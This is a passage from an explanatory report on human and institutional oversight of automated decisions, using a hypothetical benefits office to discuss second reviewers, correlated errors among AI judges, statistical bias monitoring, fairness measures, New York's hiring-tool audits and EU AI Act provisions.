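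Several trials have used AI to reduce the number of human readings. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, replaced one of two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI and one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% interval from no difference to 9% more. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies of various ways to include AI and found no significant change in cancers detected or women recalled.

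In MASAI, the largest completed randomised trial, AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on its estimate of the risk, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among about 106,000 Swedish women, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A benefits office could likewise give a second reading only to the files most likely to need one, but it would have to check that its selection method did not neglect any group.

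In November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-aided screening at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

Whoever settles disagreements can cancel out what a different kind of reader adds. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with AI in past records of about 45,600 women and had pairs of specialists arbitrate again. Accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Human readings fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53%.

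The AI or the remaining human reader had recalled 32% of the women whose cancer was found between screenings, but arbitration reduced this to 9%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it before or at the next screening. They had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer.

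These studies also looked for differences between groups of women. Warren and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reading by age, ethnicity and deprivation and found no notable differences, but most groups had too few cancers for a precise answer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which used about 116,000 mammograms, also found no systematic disparities.

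### Two people to confirm a face match

The AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either of them can stop a false one. This is equivalent to letting either benefits reviewer clear a flag, and it protects the person the system has identified. An office could also require two people to approve each override, but that rule would protect the model's output instead.

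"Separately" is a weaker condition than "independently". Under Recital 73 of the Act, both people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of the two checks could be enough. Both people could still see the same similarity score or have the same difficulty telling apart faces from an unfamiliar group.

### Votes that hide an objection

A majority vote can also overrule a reviewer who knows something the others don't. In the example of the misread insult, 100 of group B's wrong flags came with a summary that called the applicant's parents "lodgers". Suppose one reviewer on a panel of five recognises the phrase and correctly votes to clear all 100 files, while the other four each vote to clear 30% of them, independently of one another. Each file needs at least two of those four votes to reach a majority, so the panel clears only about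 35 of the 100 files that the first reviewer would have cleared alone.

AI developers face a similar problem when people disagree about how to label training data. They often keep only the majority's label, so a model learns to ignore the minority. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their system predicts how each annotator would label a new item. The developer then chooses who sits on a simulated jury, for example by giving women more seats when the item may insult women. In a trial, people who worked with such systems chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the results.

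Jury learning makes explicit whose views count, but someone still has to decide that. It also relies on predictions of jurors' judgments, which may be poor for people who have contributed few labels. A benefits office can apply the same principle with real people by having reviewers who know the dialect decide on disputed phrases.

Discussion can avoid some of the problems of voting, because a member who recognises the phrase can explain it to the others. Grimon and Mills cite research in which groups made better and fairer decisions than individuals when they had AI support. They think teamwork may have contributed to the good results in their child protection experiment, though they could not compare teams with individuals directly. Discussion can also spread a confident colleague's mistake, so members should record their own verdicts before they talk.

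### AI models as second reviewers

A second AI model costs far less than a second person and can read every file, but it is useful only if it does not repeat the mistakes of the model it checks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

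The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, so unanimous approval from several models is weaker evidence than it looks.

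Using models from different developers did not solve the problem, since the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Human annotators did better on the same material. Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to between four and six independent annotators, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The annotators worked without a shared AI score, so benefits reviewers who see one may be less independent.

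More capable models may not help as additional reviewers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities increased, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same among more accurate models. Adding a different kind of AI system does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by another type of AI judge.

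The mammography results are more encouraging because the AI was checking alongside a person and found some cancers that people had missed. In the benefits office, a model has already made the decision, so a person with other information is likely to add more than another model. An AI reviewer could still help choose files for a second reading, provided the office tests it on planted errors from both groups.

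### Whom to add, what they see and who decides

An office that still wants a second reviewer should consider both a candidate's catch rate and how independent their errors are from the current reviewer's. If the current reviewer catches 30% of wrong flags, adding a colleague who also catches 30% raises the total to about 40% when their errors are correlated at r = 0.5. Adding someone who catches only 20%, but whose errors are independent, raises it to 44%. That person might be a specialist in benefit rules or someone who knows the applicants' community.

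The second reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, and ideally before seeing the model's score. Deciding first did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment, but they could abandon their own answers, whereas here the office would keep both original verdicts. The office should also put some cleared files in the second reviewer's queue, so that receiving a file does not reveal what the first reviewer decided.

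Finally, the office has to decide who settles disagreements. The table assumes that each reviewer clears 30% of wrong flags and mistakenly clears 10% of correct ones, with r = 0.5 in both cases. The investigator in the last row can call applicants and request documents, and correctly settles 80% of disputes over wrong flags and 90% of those over correct ones.

| What happens when two reviewers disagree | Wrong flags cleared | Correct flags cleared |
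|---|---|---|
| No second reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| The office clears the file | 40.5% | 14.5% |
| The office upholds the flag | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| A third reviewer of the same ability decides | 26% | 6% |
| An investigator decides | 36% | 6% |

A third reviewer with the same information makes the office stricter but catches fewer wrong flags than one reviewer working alone. Only the investigator improves on the single reviewer in both columns. The two reviewers would disagree on about 405 of the 2,500 files, so the office could spend more time on each dispute than on an ordinary review. The investigator should see both reviewers' reasons but not be told which of them is more senior.

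## Monitoring the decisions in aggregate

A second reviewer saves some honest applicants from refusal, but those in group B still face twice the risk unless somebody finds out why the model treats them differently. A reviewer working file by file cannot see that difference, but an analyst with a record of all 20,000 applications would probably find it within a few months without opening a file.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat aggregate monitoring as a separate layer of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch how the system behaves over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Comparing groups is mainly the job of systemic overseers. They also stress that oversight does not arise by accident, so an organisation has to assign each task to particular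 people and train them. The benefits office has 25 real-time overseers but no systemic overseers.

### The procedure

The office needs to do six things, in this order:

1. Log every output, override and outcome. The log should include the model's version, its score, any flag and the reason for it, the reviewer's decision, and the result of any appeal or later investigation.
2. Keep the applications that the model passed. They make up 17,500 of the 20,000, and nobody can calculate a flag rate without them.
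3. Choose the groups and measures before looking at the results. An analyst who chooses afterwards can often find a measure on which the system looks fair.
4. Set an alarm level, meaning a gap large enough that the office has to act.
5. Name the person who must respond, with a deadline and the power to suspend a type of flag.
6. When the alarm goes off, read a sample of the files behind the gap.

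The log should record the model's version because a software update can create a gap overnight, and figures that combine two versions will make that gap harder to see. The fifth step is easy to neglect. Sandra Palmen's memo on the Dutch childcare benefits contained the evidence, but nobody was required to respond to it.

### How many applications it takes

Staff soon ignore an alarm that keeps going off by chance, so the office needs to know how much data a comparison requires. Statisticians commonly set two standards. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the true rates are equal. A test with 80% power detects a real gap of a given size 80% of the time. To tell two flag rates, p₁ and p₂, apart to both standards, the office needs roughly this many applications from each group:

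(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For flag rates of 10% and 15%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680. A slightly more exact formula gives about 690. Each group submits about 830 applications a month, so less than a month's intake is enough.

Gaps that affect small groups take much longer to detect. Suppose 200 of group A's applicants each year belong to a small religious community, and the model flags 15% of them but only 10% of everyone else in group A. The office needs fewer applications from the community, about 320, because the rate for everyone else is already known very precisely. But 320 applications take more than a year and a half to arrive, and if the office tested after one year, it would miss the gap more than a third of the time. For a group this small, it is quicker to read the flagged files than to wait for enough applications to test, because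 the model flags only about 30 members a year and someone who knows the community could read all of their files.

Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If the office tests at the 5% level every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year even with an unbiased model, and more if it compares several pairs of groups. Setting the alarm at 3 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical chance variation in a measured gap, would reduce the risk to about 3% a year. The real gap between groups A and B averages about 3.1 standard errors in one month's data, so the alarm would go off in roughly half of all months, with a 90% chance of at least one alarm in the first three.

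With enough data, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. Two years of applications would be enough to distinguish a 10% flag rate from an 11% one, and the office may not want to suspend its model over that difference. It could also require a minimum gap, such as one group's flag rate being at least 1.2 times the other's.

### How the measure decides the verdict

The four-fifths rule is a US guideline for hiring. Federal agencies have generally regarded a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the rule has shaped many audits of algorithms, although it is not the legal standard for discrimination.

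Suppose the city's lawyers apply the rule to the share of applications that the model passes without a flag. That share is 90% in group A and 85% in group B, and 85/90 is 0.94, well above 0.8. If they compare flag rates for the same decisions instead, 10/15 is 0.67, which looks like a clear failure. When a bad outcome is fairly rare, most people in every group avoid it, so the ratio between the groups' pass rates stays close to 1. The model could flag 28% of group B, nearly three times the rate in group A, and the office would still meet the rule on the first calculation.

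| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications passed without a flag | 90% | 85% | 0.94, passes the four-fifths rule |
| Applications flagged | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Sound applications flagged | 5.3% | 10.5% | 2.0 times |
| Irregular applications flagged | 100% | 100% | Equal |
| Flags that are wrong | 50% | 67% | 1.3 times |

Researchers have names for equality on most of these rows. Under statistical parity, also called demographic parity, the model flags the same share of each group, regardless of who deserves a flag. Under equal opportunity, people who deserve the good outcome are equally likely to get it in both groups, so honest applicants face the same risk of a flag. Equalised odds also requires that irregular applications be equally likely to get a flag in both groups. Under predictive parity, a flagged application is equally likely to be irregular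 in both groups.

For a benefits office, the row on sound applications probably matters most because it shows the harm to people who have done nothing wrong. The flag rate is still useful as an early warning because the office can calculate it immediately, without knowing which applications were sound.

### When the measures conflict

An office can't always satisfy all of these measures. Suppose that irregular applications really were more common in group B, with 500 in A and 1,000 in B, and that the model flagged all of them plus 5% of the sound applications in each group. Honest applicants in both groups would face the same risk of being flagged. But the model would flag 975 files from A and 1,450 from B, and 49% of A's flags would be wrong, compared with 31% of B's.

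To flag 975 claims in each group, the office would have to drop 475 flags from group B. Only 450 of B's flags are wrong, so it would have to pay at least 25 irregular claims. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, it could cut the wrong flags in group A from 475 to 225, but an honest applicant from B would then be about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from A.

Better tuning cannot remove this conflict. Let p be the share of a group's applications that are irregular, t the share of irregular applications that the model flags, and f the share of sound ones that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

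pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, this share must also differ, unless the model flags no irregular applications or no sound ones. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and it is better to decide openly at the third step than to leave the choice to whoever writes the software.

### Totals that mislead

A gap can also appear or reverse when an analyst splits the figures, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose the office handles two benefits:

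| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit | 440 of 2,000 (22%) | 1,260 of 6,000 (21%) |
| Child benefit | 560 of 8,000 (7%) | 240 of 4,000 (6%) |
| Both | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) |

The model flags group B slightly less often for each benefit but much more often overall, because group B makes more housing claims and the model flags a large share of those. Splitting the figures by benefit shows where the gap arises, but whether the gap is justified depends on why the model flags so many housing claims. If it misreads tenancy agreements, group B still suffers most of the errors. The office should look at both the totals and the split, and ask whether the type of benefit is a good reason for treating people differently.

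The office's records of who was honest can mislead it even more. Suppose the analyst treats every flag that reviewers cleared as wrong and every flag they upheld as right, and that reviewers clear half of the wrong flags in group A but only a fifth in group B. The log would show 250 wrong flags in A and 200 in B. An honest applicant's risk of being flagged would appear to be 2.7% in group A, when it is really 5.3%, and 2.3% in group B, when it is really 10.5%. The log would also show 750 irregular applications from A and 1,300 from B, when there were 500 from each. The reviewers' bias would therefore make the model look fair and group B look more dishonest. A new model trained on those records would learn to flag group B even more often.

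To avoid this, the office needs outcomes that do not come from its reviewers. It could draw flags at random and have investigators check them fully without seeing what the reviewer decided. About 135 flags from each group would be enough to distinguish a group with 50% of its flags wrong from one with 67% wrong, with the same statistical power as before. The office also needs a random sample of passed applications, in case the model lets through more irregular claims from one group than from the other.

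### Holding data on protected traits

The office can make these comparisons only if it knows who belongs to which group. If group B is an ethnic minority, that information falls under the special categories of personal data that the GDPR protects most strictly, along with data on health, disability and political opinions.

In 2026, the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act, permitting the processing of such data to counter bias. The article's opening, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows providers of high-risk systems to process the data only to the extent strictly necessary and with safeguards for people's rights. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, adds in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that organisations may rely on the article only if anonymised or synthetic data would not achieve the purpose.

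In a briefing from shortly before the final adoption, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) explains that public authorities and employers that use AI systems can rely on the permission, as can developers, whatever the system's level of risk and without people's consent. They may not reuse the data for other purposes or pass it to third parties. The duty to test for bias remains narrower and falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. A city benefits office may therefore hold the data for this purpose, but the article does not require it to test for bias.

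EDF objects to the change, arguing that organisations will mostly decide for themselves whether they need the data and whether they have stayed within the limits, and that a ban on reuse means little if nobody checks. European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions have warned that the approach could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts wanted the law to exclude children's data altogether.

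These concerns are serious for a city office, because a list of residents who belong to a persecuted minority could do great harm if misused. But without the data, the office cannot tell whether it is refusing those people unfairly. According to the sample-size calculation, the office needs group data for about 1,400 applicants, 7% of the year's total, to detect the gap in flag rates. It could ask a random sample which group they belong to, store the answers where neither the reviewers nor the model can reach them, and delete them after the analysis. Some people will decline to answer, though, and this method does not work for a community with 200 applicants a year.

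Synthetic data would not help much here. EDF describes one form of it, in which software replaces a real 35-year-old electrician with a fictional 36-year-old plumber while preserving the patterns in the data. The fictional records may carry over the biases and gaps of the originals, and they cannot show how the office treated real applicants.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required a form of aggregate monitoring since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require audits to cover disability, pregnancy or age. Because the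 audits measure only this one type of disparity, *Null Compliance* (2024) calls them disparate impact audits instead of bias audits.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for the published audits for more than a year and found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. One possible reason for the low number is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters have the final say may therefore conclude that it does not need an audit. Human review can thus take a tool outside the New York law, as it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

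The audits that do exist have serious weaknesses:

- Employers may pool their data with other companies', so a reader often cannot tell whether an audit describes the employer that published it. As in Simpson's paradox, the pooled figure can look fine when one employer's does not.
- For tools that score candidates, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer may set its cut-off much higher, where the gap could be quite different.
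- If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In one case, this consisted of scores from a random number generator.
- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. They then calculated how much the missing data could change the results. In the most extreme case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

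The benefits office would have the same difficulty. Suppose it doesn't know which group 4,000 applicants belong to, and the model flagged 500 of them. Among applicants whose group is known, the flag rates are 10% in group A and 15% in group B. If all 500 flagged applicants came from A and the other 3,500 came from B, the true rates would be 15.3% in A and 10.4% in B, the reverse of what the office had measured. That extreme is very unlikely, but the office should publish the number of applicants whose group is unknown and find out whether one group is less willing to disclose it.

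The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city had also enforced the law badly. The Comptroller's assessment, published in December 2025, covered enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in the law's first two years. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". Of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about these tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same ones and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not used its own workbook for such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

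The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. Much of the work the law firm describes concerns prices and subscriptions, so it is too soon to say how much the changes will help with oversight of hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

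A federal proposal could weaken the law by removing the source of its racial and sex categories. Those categories come from a workforce demographics report that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. According to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the agency has voted to propose abolishing those reports.

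New York's experience suggests that calculation alone achieves little. The city required the third step of the procedure and part of the first, but set no alarm level, and for two years nobody competently checked the results. The benefits office would have passed a New York audit with its ratio of 0.94.

### Finding the decisions behind a gap

Once the office knows that a gap exists, it has to work out which of group B's 1,500 flags to look at first. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a way to do this. The method takes one applicant and changes their protected traits, and any details that stand in for those traits, to the values of the advantaged group. It leaves the qualifications alone and runs the model again. The difference between the two scores is

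Δ = original score − score after the change

A negative Δ means the protected details lowered the score. If the model rejected the applicant but would have accepted them after the change, Barach counts the applicant as harmed.

Barach tested the method on two public datasets. In one, a model used US census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, as a stand-in for a hiring decision. The method identified about 130 of the 14,653 people in the test set as harmed. Reviewers who read the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% if they spent the same effort on members of disadvantaged groups in no particular order.

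The size of the change matters only relative to the score's distance from the cut-off. An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by the share of the score that came from protected details, and it did worse than chance at identifying the affected decisions. Many applicants with a high share were so far below the cut-off that the change could not have helped them.

The advantage shrinks as reviewers try to find more of the harmed people. They would need to read only 1% of decisions to find half of them, but 34% to find four-fifths. The comparison also favours the method, because Barach defined a biased decision as one that flips when the protected details change, and the method measures nearly the same thing. The paper does not test whether a court or an experienced caseworker would consider those decisions unjust. Barach also trained the models himself and gave them race and sex as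 inputs, which many real systems do not have.

The explanations can also be incomplete. One applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the change. In the explanation, the loss is split among sex, age and race, but their amounts add up to only 21.5 of the roughly 38 points, probably because the explanation is based on a simplified copy of the model.

The test's most important limit is that it changes only the details on its list. When Barach reversed all the flipped decisions in the census data, the selection rate for women rose from 8% of the men's rate to 45%, still far below four-fifths. Women and men also differ in education and working hours, which the method treats as qualifications.

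If a reviewer reports that the model seems to misread a certain employment contract, the benefits office could use the method to test this suspicion. It could replace that contract in each flagged file with the type most common in group A, run the model again and see which flags disappear. In the example, 500 would disappear, and reviewers could start with those. If nobody suspected the contract, it would not be on the list, and the test would find nothing. The comparison between groups would still show the gap, which would be a reason to keep looking.

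### What a gap proves

Managers often object, correctly, that a gap between groups does not prove injustice, since some gaps have a good reason.

US employment law has long treated a disparity as the start of an inquiry that proceeds in stages. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* sets out the test for disparate impact, meaning a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on one group. The person complaining must first show that a particular practice produces the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that causes less disparity.

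The US government is trying to abandon this approach. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, then removed its references to the guidelines, citing the opinion's argument that they encourage employers to take race into account. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method and does not depend on one theory of discrimination.

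The concern behind the opinion also applies to the benefits office. A manager who has to make the gap disappear could tell reviewers to clear more of group B's flags, whether or not those flags are wrong. The flag and refusal rates would look better, but the office would pay more irregular claims. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation of the files, and the office should not set a target for the gap itself.

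The investigation needs the skills of a case reviewer. Suppose the office draws 50 flagged files at random from each group, and a specialist in benefit rules reads them with someone who knows group B. A third of group B's flags involve the misread contract, so about 17 of its 50 files would contain it. If the contract is rare in group A, the readers would soon notice the difference. A reviewer who saw the same contract twenty times in a year, mixed in with other files, had much less reason to notice a pattern.

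Each flag may look defensible by itself, like the choices in the University of Washington's hiring experiment, so the readers should also see some applications that the model passed. The office could pair flagged files from group B with similar files from group A that the model passed. If the readers cannot explain why the model treated the two differently, the office can raise the difference with the developer.

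Sometimes the readers will find that a gap in flag rates has a cause unrelated to the model. If large households more often leave out a document, the office should ask whether it needs the document or could get the same information from its own records. If it needs the document, a clearer form might reduce the gap. And if investigators find that irregular claims are more common in one group, the office can accept a difference in flag rates, provided that honest applicants in both groups face the same risk of being flagged.

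Case review is also still necessary when the comparison shows no gap between groups. If the model misread the wages of 500 honest applicants in each group, the office would refuse 1,000 people who were entitled to the money, but the comparison would show no gap, and only someone who checked the payslips would find the errors.

In the example, the developer corrects how the model reads the contract, which removes 500 wrong flags in group B. The model then flags 1,000 files from each group, and an honest applicant's risk of being flagged is 5.3% in both. The analyst can confirm this from the next few months' figures. The 25 reviewers still have 1,000 wrong flags a year to find.

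## Sharing oversight with affected people and outside bodies

The reviewers, the analyst and the managers who receive their reports all work for the benefits office. If they decide that a gap between groups is acceptable, or never look for one, nobody outside will know. Distributed oversight means dividing the work of detecting, judging and correcting harm among several people or bodies with different information and powers. The office's own staff can do part of this work, but outsiders hold some of the information and powers.

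### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

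He finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that little evidence supports them. In most of the research he reviewed, people misjudged when an algorithm was wrong and often made decisions worse by overriding it. Police in London, for example, believed a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. Asking for "meaningful" input does not solve the problem, because none of the policies define the term. The elements they mention, such as explanations of the output, often fail to improve decisions.

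The second flaw is that, if reviewers provide little protection, requiring them makes a bad system look safe and lets managers blame the reviewer when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false face match. The police chief blamed the investigators and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they had chosen the system.

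Green also criticises a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court on COMPAS, the tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and if the score does change sentences, its errors matter.

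The first flaw now looks less general than Green suggests. He acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline overrode many errors, and later research found that child welfare workers there had narrowed a racial gap. The second flaw applies even to excellent reviewers, because they can correct a model's outputs but have no say in whether the office uses the model. Green advises policymakers who do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides to improve it or stop using it. By that standard, the benefits office, where 60% of flags are wrong, should work on its model before looking for better reviewers.

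### Evidence and public approval before use

Green proposes that a government agency should have to go through two stages before it uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, it justifies the algorithm in writing. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police, however accurate the algorithms become. For other uses, whether the agency adopts the algorithm should depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

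| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is untrustworthy | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| Algorithm is trustworthy | The algorithm makes most or all of the decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that they do so effectively. Green suggests testing this in experiments, first with volunteers and then with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring it after launch. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests in advance.

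In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the City Council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The department publishes a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting.

Most of the benefits office's decisions, such as whether an income is below the limit, need little discretion. But its model is untrustworthy, so the office would have to prove that the model helps. It could give reviewers old files with known answers, half of them with the model's flags and half without, and compare their decisions. If reviewers did no better with the flags, Green would not let the office use the model.

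### Six principles of distrust

Green focuses on what happens before a system is launched, while Johann Laux, a legal scholar who wrote about the AI Act when it was still a draft, focuses on the overseers, including auditors and appeal boards. They may lack competence or have reasons to ignore problems. Laux draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. People can risk trusting a government because elections and courts protect them if it betrays them.

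Laux derives six principles for human oversight, which the benefits office could apply as follows.

| Principle | What it requires | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers are competent and have the right incentives | Publish how reviewers did on planted errors |
| Periodical mandates | Regular replacement of outside auditors | Change the auditor every three years |
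| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together, in case one is mistaken or corrupt | Let a panel judge whether a gap is justified |
| Limited competence of institutions | No single body with control of everything | Keep the analyst who measures a gap from deciding what to do about it |
| Justiciability and accountability | A way to appeal or sue when oversight fails | Explain the flag and the right of appeal in every refusal letter |
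| Transparency | Public information that lay people can understand | Publish refusal rates by group |

Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years has less time to become dependent on the client but also less time to learn how the system works. He expects the principles to guard against bad incentives more reliably than they improve competence.

Laux also thinks the two people the AI Act requires to check a face match are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and would add a third if the aim is competence. In the benefits office, though, a third person helped only by bringing new information.

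### What outsiders can see and do

Applicants know things their files do not show. They may remember sending the landlord's letter that the office cannot find, or have misunderstood a question on the form. An appeal may reverse a refusal, and occasionally leads a court to change how officials apply a rule. But Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Keita (2025), in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*, reports on a panel at which Nele Roekens, of the Belgian equality body Unia, discussed why so few people file formal complaints about algorithms. Many do not know enough about what happened, and the effort may seem too great for the likely result.

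The number of appeals can therefore mislead the office. At a catch rate of 30%, it wrongly refuses 350 honest applicants from group A and 700 from group B. If 4% of them appeal and win, the office will see 14 successful appeals from A and 28 from B, which is a useful warning. But if people in group B are half as likely to appeal, perhaps because they find the letters hard to read, the office will see 14 from each group and may conclude that it treats them equally.

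A participation council is an advisory group of benefit recipients and people who speak for them. Its members know how an investigation affects a household, and they can ask whether the office needs the model at all. Such a council may only be able to give advice, as in Amsterdam.

Equality bodies are independent institutions that help victims of discrimination, carry out research and make recommendations. Because they hear from people about many organisations, they may recognise that several organisations share a fault that each thinks is unique to it. Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, as originally adopted, lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request any documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. They can also request a test of the system. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the market surveillance authority,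 which enforces the Act nationally, must then organise the test and closely involve the body that requested it. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) is a guide to such investigations for equality bodies.

Article 77 gives these bodies information but not the power to switch a system off. The market surveillance authority has stronger powers. Under the amended Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to this authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must inform the Article 77 bodies if the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights law. But providers cannot report a gap between groups if nobody has measured it, so the reporting duty achieves little without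 aggregate monitoring.

The Article 77 powers also had an uneven start. Member states had until 2 November 2024 to list the bodies that hold them, and Italy missed the deadline (Paolucci, *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*). Ireland's human rights and equality commission warned that parts of some draft EU guidance could narrow the powers too far (IHREC, *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*). Until the Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems start, equality bodies will have little documentation to request.

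An outside auditor can examine the code and the records of every application, and may have seen the same fault at another organisation. But the auditor's power usually comes from a contract, so the auditor can refuse to approve a system, but the client may be free to ignore the findings or keep them private. Laux worries that auditors who want another contract will be lenient, which is a reason for someone other than the office's managers to appoint them.

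Journalists can investigate questions that the organisation never asked, and they exert pressure mainly through publicity. Rotterdam agreed to give reporters the outline of its welfare fraud algorithm and accidentally included the training data, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Most Dutch authorities kept such systems from reporters and researchers, citing privacy and intellectual property. The reporters found that Rotterdam's algorithm ranked people partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*). But journalists usually start investigating after a system is in use, and they may struggle to obtain the records.

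### What a crowd thinks worth investigating

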